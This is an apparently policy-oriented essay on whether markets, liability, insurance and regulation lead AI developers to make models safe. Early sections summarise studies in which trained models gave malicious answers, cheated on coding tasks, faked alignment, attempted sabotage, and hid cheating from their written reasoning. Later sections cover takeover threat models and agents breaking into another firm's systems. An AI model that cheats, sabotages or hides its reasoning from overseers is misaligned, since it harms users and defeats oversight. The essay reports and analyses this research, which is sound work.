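Some experiments suggest that the public properties are hard to separate from the private ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet on a selected set of questions, the trained model gave malicious advice or answers such as that AI should enslave humans about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned something general from the deceit.

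MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, studied cheating on coding tasks, a fault that customers want removed. They taught a model some ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself.

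This is the best evidence for joint production. When a software company pays for a model that doesn't cheat, it may also be paying to protect strangers from sabotage.

But the same study found a partial fix similar to the $4 million patch. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that judged its model by ordinary conversations would have thought the problem was solved. MacDiarmid and colleagues also largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, so in this case outsiders were protected but the customer didn't get honest work.

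Both experiments made a model worse, and the damage spread. They provide less evidence about whether improvements spread equally well, which the default-market thesis requires.

Whether firms supply the public properties also depends on why models misbehave. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, doubts that today's models are secretly pursuing a long-term goal. He thinks they mostly seek rewards and good grades. If so, the stricter checks that customers want should also remove much of the danger to others. But Schoen warns that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly like one that is gaming a test. If it did, customers could not tell which model was safer, so they would have no reason to pay more for it.

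### When training hides the fault

Training can also make a fault harder to see without removing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model that Google sells, in which a penalty for cheating also fell on this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

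| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If cheating rose by 26%, unmentioned cheats became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused more cheats to go unmentioned.

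Google applied the penalty by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google also has a commercial reason for this policy, because deployers need readable reasoning to catch cheating on their own work. The run shows that training against the signs of a problem can improve the signs while the problem gets worse, though one small run can't show how often developers hide faults this way.

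### Safe enough to sell

Alignment work that firms do for paying customers may lower the risk to outsiders and still leave them worse off if it moves a system into the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe. An example with a single large accident shows how wide that valley can be.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and bring society $300 million, including the developer's gain. An accident would cost $4 billion, of which the developer would bear 5%, or $200 million.

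| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$20 million | No | $0 |
| 40% | $20 million | Yes | −$1.3 billion |
| 10% | $80 million | Yes | −$100 million |
| 5% | $90 million | Yes | $100 million |

Cutting the chance of an accident from 60% to 40% costs society an expected $1.3 billion, because the developer then releases the model. The developer releases it whenever the chance is below 100/200, or 50%, but society gains only when the chance is below 300/4,000, or 7.5%. The valley is the range between these two figures.

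The valley exists because the developer gets a third of the benefit but bears only a twentieth of the harm. If it bore a third of the harm too, both thresholds would be 7.5% and the valley would disappear. If it bore more than a third, it would hold back some models that society would be better off having. Guest and colleagues suspect that developers bear a smaller share of the harm than of the benefit, though they did not try to measure either share. They suggest that a promise to give away profits above some very high level might help. A developer that kept half of the $100 million would release the model only if the chance of an accident was below 25%.

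Enough safety work brings the chance below 7.5%, so the valley is not an argument against doing it. The danger comes from stopping partway, as a developer with a low capture share is likely to do.

The developer in this example knows the risk, but Guest and colleagues also worry that alignment work can create a false sense of security by removing the obvious faults first. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, behaved badly in public. Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make it less blatantly misaligned, but those methods might not have worked on more capable systems. Guest and colleagues think the failure may have been good for the world, since it did little harm and made many people aware of the problem.

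A third problem is that joint production can speed up the arrival of new dangers as well as reduce the present ones. Training on human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, and a more useful model earns more revenue, which its developer can spend on a more capable successor. It is hard to say how much this matters, because developers were already spending heavily on more capable models.

### Obedient systems and harmful owners

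An AI system that obeys its owner is dangerous when the owner wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is the person or organisation whose wishes the system follows. A totalitarian government, for example, could use a reliable AI system for mass surveillance. Better alignment would make the system more useful to that government and less likely to cause an accident that might deter the government from using it.

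The stalker who asks the furniture chatbot for an address is a different case, because neither of the chatbot's principals, the developer and the retailer, wants to help him. Better alignment with them therefore protects his victim. But it doesn't protect anyone from the principals themselves, or from a person who has obtained the model's weights and can become its principal. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who removed most of a language model's safety features with a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers.

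*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) extends the problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as future AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability. An AGI with the wrong goals might take control from humanity, and a small group might do the same with an AGI that faithfully served it. Efforts to prevent a takeover by AGI could therefore make a takeover by such a group more likely.

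They do not think this trade-off is inevitable. If a system were aligned with the interests of everyone it affects, there would be no excluded group to use it against. Developers might also give a system limited goals, so that it had less reason to seek power, or align it only with what its owners want today. A system aligned only with today's wants would not follow its owners if they later changed their minds. That would make long, complicated misuse harder, but the mismatch between its goals and theirs could itself become dangerous.

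But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques increase the risk of misuse in practice. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it a better source of dangerous information. Training it to refuse dangerous requests only partly offsets this, because users find ways around the refusals. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged a similar problem with constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies much of the feedback for training. They wrote that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" as well as good ones.

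The evidence that misuse of this kind would be catastrophic is less settled. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which people with a language model did not plan a biological attack significantly better than people with only the internet. They also cite more recent results from developers that suggest models are becoming more useful for such work. Because they assume much greater abilities in their argument about AGI, the early null results are only weak evidence against it.

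The trade-off matters even at lower stakes. Markets supply obedience well, but an obedient system can still harm others. The pricing agents that kept prices high were following their instructions. The more obedient and capable a system is, the more harm a bad principal can do with it. This makes resistance to misuse more valuable to potential victims, who still don't pay for it.

### Who pays for good intentions?

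If safety costs extra, a company might still pay for it because the people involved care about more than money. Customers may bear the cost through higher prices, employees through lower pay, or shareholders through lower returns. The economist Milton Friedman objected in 1970 that managers who reduce returns for the sake of social responsibility are spending the stockholders' money. The usual reply is that some stockholders, customers and employees want it spent that way.

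Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, modelled profit-maximising firms that can attract customers by producing public goods or reducing public harms. They found that such firms produce exactly as much of a public good as the standard theory of voluntary contributions predicts, so selling the good together with a product does not stop people from free-riding.

Suppose 100 customers value a safeguard equally, and its benefits follow the square-root curve used earlier. Each customer receives a hundredth of the total benefit, a capture share of 0.01, and together they pay for a ten-thousandth of the ideal amount.

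People are often more generous than this. Many want to do their part or avoid supporting a harmful company, even if their own purchase makes almost no difference. They aren't tempted to free-ride, because they value their own contribution and not just the total. But they may be satisfied by anything that looks like a contribution. Customers who can't judge safety research are easily satisfied by what Guest and colleagues call safety-washing, which is work that developers do mainly to appear safe.

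Employees are better placed than customers to act on their values. They can see more of what the company does, and a skilled researcher who threatens to leave may be hard to replace. A developer with a reputation for caution may also recruit more easily. Many people who join AI companies are especially worried about catastrophes, so employee influence could help explain why companies' safety frameworks concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks, even though their legal exposure is often clearer for other harms.

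### Cooperation and the fear of a shared scandal

Goodwill may survive competition if rivals expect each other to show it too. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treat this as a collective action problem, like the race between two developers for a $10 billion market described earlier. They consider it a worst-case assumption that companies care only about profit, and warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

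In their model, it makes sense for a developer to be careful when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Here p is the probability that a developer's rival will be careful. The developer's payoff is a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it races and d if both race. Askell and colleagues derive five ways to encourage cooperation: raising trust (p), raising the gains from mutual care (a), reducing the loss from being careful alone (which raises b), and lowering the payoffs from racing alone (c) or together (d).

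Trust alone may not be enough, though. In the race for the $10 billion market, the payoffs in billions of dollars were a = 3, b = −6, c = 4 and d = −5. Racing was worth $1 billion more whatever the rival did, so even complete trust would not have made either developer careful. If customers and regulators imposed a $2 billion penalty on a developer that raced alone, c would fall to 2. Trust would then matter, because being careful would be more profitable whenever p was above 50%.

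Repeated dealings can also reduce that reward, because a developer that breaks an agreement now may lose its rivals' cooperation later. They help less if one developer could gain a lasting lead in a single step, since it might never need that cooperation again.

The risk of an industry-wide scandal could penalize racing without any agreement. Suppose each developer that races adds a 10% chance of a scandal that costs each of the two developers $15 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. Racing then has an expected loss of $1.5 billion, more than the $1 billion it gains, so both developers do better by being careful. Each would still ignore the $1.5 billion that its racing costs the other. The industry's good reputation is a public good among its members, and each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the industry adds members.

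Other industries have tried to protect such a reputation. US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and US chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. Mandatory insurance might give AI developers a similar reason to watch each other, by making them share the cost of one another's accidents.

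So far, the chatbot industry has less reason to fear that one firm's scandal will hurt the rest. Grok's share of the US market rose during the scandal over sexualised images, and there is little sign that customers turned against chatbots in general. A much worse incident could change that, but it would motivate developers to take precautions only if they feared it beforehand.

Firms cooperate more easily when none of them has to give up a lead. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure which pressures in training make bad traits more common. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers, helped write it. Such research benefits every developer, but it does not commit any of them to delay a release when the results are bad.

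### Missions, shareholders and staff in 2026

Anthropic has made a legal commitment of a sort by being set up as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law, under which it is incorporated, requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This gives directors room to protect outsiders, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance these interests.

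Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The money could pay for a great deal of safety work, but many of the new shareholders probably bought for the returns and may object if caution lowers them. After only a few weeks of trading, we can't tell which effect will be stronger.

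Anthropic's publications give mixed evidence. In November, Cheng pointed out that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of its highest-priority goals, had no alignment goal, though this doesn't mean that the work has stopped. Anthropic also published the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, disclosing an unflattering weakness in the kind of training it uses and telling rivals how to reduce it. A company that cared only about its next sale would have had little reason to do that, although such research also helps its reputation and recruitment.

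Some employees concluded that goodwill was not enough. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

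Resignations can warn the public and embarrass a company into changing, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next risky decision. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, urged safety-minded staff to leave anyway. If many did, developers would lose scarce talent, and the remaining staff would probably care less about safety on average. Whether the public gained would depend on how much influence the departing staff had inside their companies.

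On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

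The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A developer has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and could be justified in firing someone who broke its rules with good motives. But if researchers can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get them fired, some will say less than they should, whatever the company intended. The goodwill of safety staff benefits the public only if the staff can act on it, and their employer largely decides how much they can do.

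## Which policies work when the harmed person can be identified?

Better information and a law against misleading customers may be enough to protect the furniture retailer's customer, but the stalker's victim is safer if the companies behind the chatbot expect to pay for harm done to her.

### Making hidden quality visible

Four policies can help people who cannot judge a system's quality for themselves.

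| Policy | How it helps | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests | Buyers can compare how often models cheat or flatter | Tasks that resemble real use | Developers train for the test and neglect everything else |
| Independent audits | An outsider checks a company's claims against its records | Access to the records | The auditor overlooks problems to keep the client |
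| Certification | Buyers see a simple pass or fail | A strict standard and regular renewal | Too many bad systems pass |
| Bans on deception | False claims become expensive | A regulator with money and expertise | Companies make vaguer claims |

Deployers can use published tests more easily than ordinary users. A bank choosing an agent has staff who can read Gray Swan's cheating rates and ask what the tests left out, but someone who wants advice about a job offer is unlikely to look them up. A certificate is easier for that person to use, as long as few bad systems have one.

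Suppose half of all advice chatbots are honest. An honest one is worth $10 a month to a user and costs $8 to run, while a dishonest one is worth only $4. Users who can't tell them apart will pay the average value, $7, so the honest chatbots lose money and close. A certificate that costs $1 a month per user would keep them in business if only honest chatbots could get it, because users would pay $10 for a certified one. But if a third of the dishonest chatbots also get it, a quarter of certified chatbots are dishonest. Users will then pay only $8.50, less than the $9 it costs to run and certify an honest chatbot. The honest chatbots can stay in business only if the certifier passes no more than one in five of the dishonest ones.

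The certifier therefore needs a reason to be strict. If the developer pays for the audit, a strict auditor may lose the contract. An insurer has the opposite incentive, because it pays when a system it approved causes harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this makes insurers' public assessments credible. It gives the example of car insurers, which jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles withstand crashes. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from its conclusions.

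A certificate should also lapse when the developer changes the model. OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic in two days, so a certificate issued the week before would no longer have been accurate.

In the theoretical work that Trout reviews, firms fall further short of the right level of care when customers are less able to judge a product's safety, and liability can then help. Once firms can prove their safety through disclosure or outside checks, more liability has mixed effects. Good certificates may therefore make customer lawsuits less necessary, but they do little for the stalker's victim, because she doesn't choose the chatbot.

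### Deceptive claims about safety

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The ban on unfair practices suits credence goods, since people cannot easily avoid a fault they cannot detect.

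In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With these documents, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what the company knew, which customers cannot do themselves.

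On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies, which the agency did not name, had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and require it to change the design of its models. This is some evidence that enforcement can affect a developer's plans before any finding of wrongdoing.

*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that news of the investigation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. Government enforcement and self-regulation can reinforce each other. A company that advertises a voluntary promise and then breaks it may have deceived its customers, so a law against deception can help enforce the promise. But the same law may lead companies to promise less.

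Enforcement also depends on whom the regulator chooses to pursue. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the investigation appears to confirm this. If companies believe politics determines who gets investigated, they have less reason to expect good behaviour to protect them.

States have gone further and sued. Florida was the first, in June, accusing OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Texas has also sued under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

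The main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders.

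Penalties matter most where the capture share is negative, as it is for a retailer that loses $40 whenever its chatbot talks a customer out of a useless warranty. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation in its suit over Grok. Penalties of that size would make it unprofitable to mislead customers about warranties if the state punished more than 1.6% of the misleading sales. The FTC is in a weaker position because it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It has to obtain an order first, and can then fine the company for breaking that order.

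A lawsuit against one company leaves its rivals free to continue the same practices. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the required safety measures did not apply to other companies, and that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI likewise wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This position suits OpenAI as a defendant, but it also makes economic sense, because users tend to prefer an ordinary chatbot to a less agreeable one. An order that made only ChatGPT less flattering could therefore send some of them to more flattering rivals.

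### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has similar rules on disclosure and suicide, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

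The right to sue matters because a small loss would otherwise rarely justify a lawyer's fee. But the California law does not forbid chatbots from pressuring users who say goodbye. An earlier draft would have restricted tactics for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that part. Under such a restriction, a companion app that earns 5 cents by keeping a user for ten more minutes would lose money on the tactic if just one in 10,000 of those users won $1,000. Users would still have to show an injury, which is difficult for someone who only went to bed late.

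A more basic limit of the disclosure rule is that people can know a companion is an AI system and stay with it anyway, as the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed did. Reminders may help people who lose track of time or become confused, but they do not make it easier to leave a companion that discourages leaving. The law also excludes chatbots that only provide customer service, so it would not apply to the furniture retailer's chatbot.

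### How liability raises the level of care

Someone harmed by a chatbot they never used has to rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Suppose a developer's model would enable $50 million of harm to outsiders each year without safeguards. Spending x million dollars on safeguards prevents 8√x million dollars of that harm, so the best amount for society is $16 million, which prevents $32 million of harm and leaves $18 million. Without liability, the developer bears 5% of the harm through damage to its reputation (a capture share of 0.05), so it spends only $40,000.

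If the developer becomes strictly liable, and victims recover 45% of their losses because some never find out who was responsible, the developer's capture share rises to 0.50. Its spending rises to $4 million, which is a hundred times as much as before but a quarter of the ideal.

A negligence rule can do better. Suppose the court requires the developer to spend $16 million on safeguards. If the developer complies, it pays no damages, and its total cost is $16.9 million, including the damage to its reputation. If it doesn't comply, its cheapest option is to spend $4 million on safeguards and bear another $17 million in damages and lost reputation, for a total of $21 million. Complying saves it $4.1 million, so it spends the full $16 million.

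| Share of losses victims recover | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.04 million | $0.04 million |
| 25% | $1.44 million | $1.44 million |
| 45% | $4 million | $16 million |
| 95% | $16 million | $16 million |

A negligence rule works better when victims recover 45% of their losses, because a developer that takes the last bit of care needed to meet the standard avoids all damages, not only those for the harm that this bit prevents. If victims recover less than about a third of their losses, ignoring the standard becomes cheaper than meeting it.

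The advantage of negligence depends on the court knowing how much care to require. If it wrongly required only $4 million, the developer would have no reason to spend more. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the developer, which knows its own model better. It also compensates victims even when the developer was careful, whereas under negligence they would bear the remaining $18 million of harm themselves. Because a strictly liable developer pays for this harm, it has a reason to withhold a product whose risks exceed its benefits even with good safeguards.

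### Liability or regulation?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better. The table applies them to two kinds of misuse.

| Factor | Liability works better when | Stalking or sexualised fakes | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The firm knows more than the regulator | The developer can see how people use the system | Governments may know more about the weapon |
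| Ability to pay | The firm can cover the harm | A large developer usually can | No developer could cover a pandemic |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims will probably sue | Better for public posts than for private chats | Poor if nobody can trace the help |
| Administrative costs | Lawsuits cost less than supervision | Reasonable for one victim, high for thousands | Supervising a few developers is probably cheaper |

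Liability is therefore a reasonable main remedy for a woman who can prove that a large company's chatbot helped her stalker. It works poorly if she never learns how he found her, or if he used a model he downloaded from a developer with no money. For biological weapons, at least three of the four factors favour required safeguards over lawsuits.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best for society. Regulators lack perfect information, and firms discount the threat of liability because victims may not sue or the firm may be unable to pay.

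In the example above, suppose a regulator requires every developer to spend at least $4 million on safeguards. When strict liability alone would induce only $1.44 million of spending, the rule nearly triples that amount. When victims recover 95% of their losses, liability leads the developer to spend $16 million, which makes up for a minimum set too low. Liability can do this only if victims can still sue a developer that has met the minimum.

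### Is a chatbot a product?

US courts apply strict liability to defective products more readily than to services or information, so developers have a strong interest in whether courts classify a chatbot as a product.

The most important ruling so far is the 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against the company behind Character.AI. Lawyers interpret it differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) emphasises that the court let a strict-liability claim proceed and rejected the argument that software is never a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that whether software is a product remained an open question, and notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits. The disagreement is partly about scope, because the judge allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed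 in it.

That distinction could decide many misuse cases. A missing age check is part of an app's design, whereas directions to a building look more like information. OpenAI is relying on such a distinction in Florida, where three suits concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

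Victims of misuse will find it much harder to sue if the court accepts the argument about factual information, but if the court rejects it too broadly, developers may refuse harmless questions because any fact might help a criminal. Courts would avoid both extremes by asking whether the developer could reasonably have recognised the danger in the conversation, though they would have to study the whole conversation and the safeguards available at the time.

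In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put a group of suits against OpenAI before one judge. The National Law Review counts twelve cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They blame its "sycophantic design" and say that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing.

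Plaintiffs in such cases usually sue on several grounds, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes. A family could therefore win on negligence even if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. The family would have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is hard when the person was already ill or in distress.

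In April, a federal judge let another suit proceed, over a man who killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling concerned whether a parallel state case should block the federal one, so it did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

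### New laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. These rules should raise the share of losses that victims recover. A company's liability also doesn't shrink merely because somebody else, such as a stalker, contributed to the harm.

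The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data files. A woman injured by her stalker might therefore have a claim, but humiliation alone would not be enough, and neither would the $60 a customer lost on a useless warranty. The directive also exempts free open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so European courts may face an argument much like OpenAI's in Florida.

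The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can act against platforms that don't.

This avoids the difficult question of who caused the harm, because the victim needs only to find the image and report it. But strangers can make many copies in 48 hours, and she has to search for them herself. The removal rule also gives a developer little reason to stop its model from making the images unless the developer also runs the platform, as with Grok and X. The rule therefore complements liability for developers rather than replacing it.

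### What insurance can add

Compulsory insurance can give a judgment-proof firm, one that could not pay for all the harm it might cause, more reason to be careful, because it turns future losses into annual premiums. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard reduces the start-up's expected loss by only $250,000, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. If the law requires insurance for the full $1 billion, the premium will be at least $10 million. The safeguard could cut the premium by $5 million, which makes the safeguard worth buying.

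This works only if the insurer notices the safeguard. If the premium stays at $10 million either way, the start-up saves nothing by adding it, and it no longer has its own $50 million at stake because the insurer will pay. The tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting clients, making them pay part of each claim, and refusing to cover firms that ignore safety standards. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

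Trout expects the greatest benefit from insurance against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. When the victims are customers, their demand already encourages safety, so insurers have less to improve. Whether insurers improve safety when the victims are outsiders depends on the kind of risk, the client, the insurer and how much insurers compete. Some insurers have set private safety codes and paid for research, while others have charged too little to win business or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout cites evidence, including a study of drilling, that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes for environmental risks.

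Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate for the leading AI developers, covering catastrophes but not routine claims. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its clients, would cover a few major developers. Because it would bear the losses of every developer it covered, it would have a reason to fund safety research that all of them could use. The mandate would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer, because the loss would then stay within the same corporate group.

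Premiums under this proposal would be hard to calculate because nobody has much experience of AI catastrophes. An insurer that set premiums far too low would give developers little reason to be careful and might be unable to pay claims. A single insurer could at least see the records of all the major developers, but without rivals it might be slow to correct a bad estimate.

Ordinary insurance may leave gaps. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A retailer whose policy has such an exclusion would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself or buy separate cover. Paying for mistakes itself gives the retailer a reason to be careful if it has enough money to cover claims, but could leave victims uncompensated if it doesn't.

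Insurance is also of limited use against deliberate misuse. A stalker cannot insure himself against the consequences of stalking, and Trout restricts the case for regulation by insurance to accidents. But a failed safeguard may still be an accident for the developer. If courts held developers liable, an insurer that covered the resulting lawsuits could demand better filters.

### Lawsuits on behalf of everyone

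Some recent cases are attempts to apply private or consumer law where the person harmed is hard to identify. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a coalition of attorneys general suggested that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, they told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, but the demand was meant to protect anyone the next test might harm.

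Public Citizen and other nonprofits went further on 12 November, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block continued development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

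Those warnings may help to show that the companies knew of the risk. But under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs normally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the catastrophe hasn't happened. State attorneys general don't have to show this, and some of the October suits against OpenAI also ask for limits on self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values. To grant either request, a judge would have to decide how much risk the public should accept from an entire technology, without a particular injury to measure it against.

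## Which policies work when the harm is spread over everyone?

Suppose a thousand companies let chatbots post on the home-repair forum, and the junk posts cost its 20,000 readers $2 each. No reader would sue over $2, but a class action could combine the claims into one worth $40,000. However, each company caused only about $40 of the damage, and finding out which posts came from which company would cost more than that.

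Better information doesn't help much either. Even if a label showed the furniture retailer exactly how much junk its chatbot adds, the retailer would have little reason to choose one that adds less, because the readers get nearly all the benefit. Information about diffuse harm is mainly useful to voters and officials, who can change the rules for every company at once. Governments can set minimum standards, charge for the harm, pay for safety work themselves, or make agreements with other governments.

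### Minimum standards

A minimum standard applies before anyone is hurt, so it doesn't depend on anyone suing, and it can influence a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The EU AI Act sets such standards for models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU market or society as a whole. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Article 55* requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

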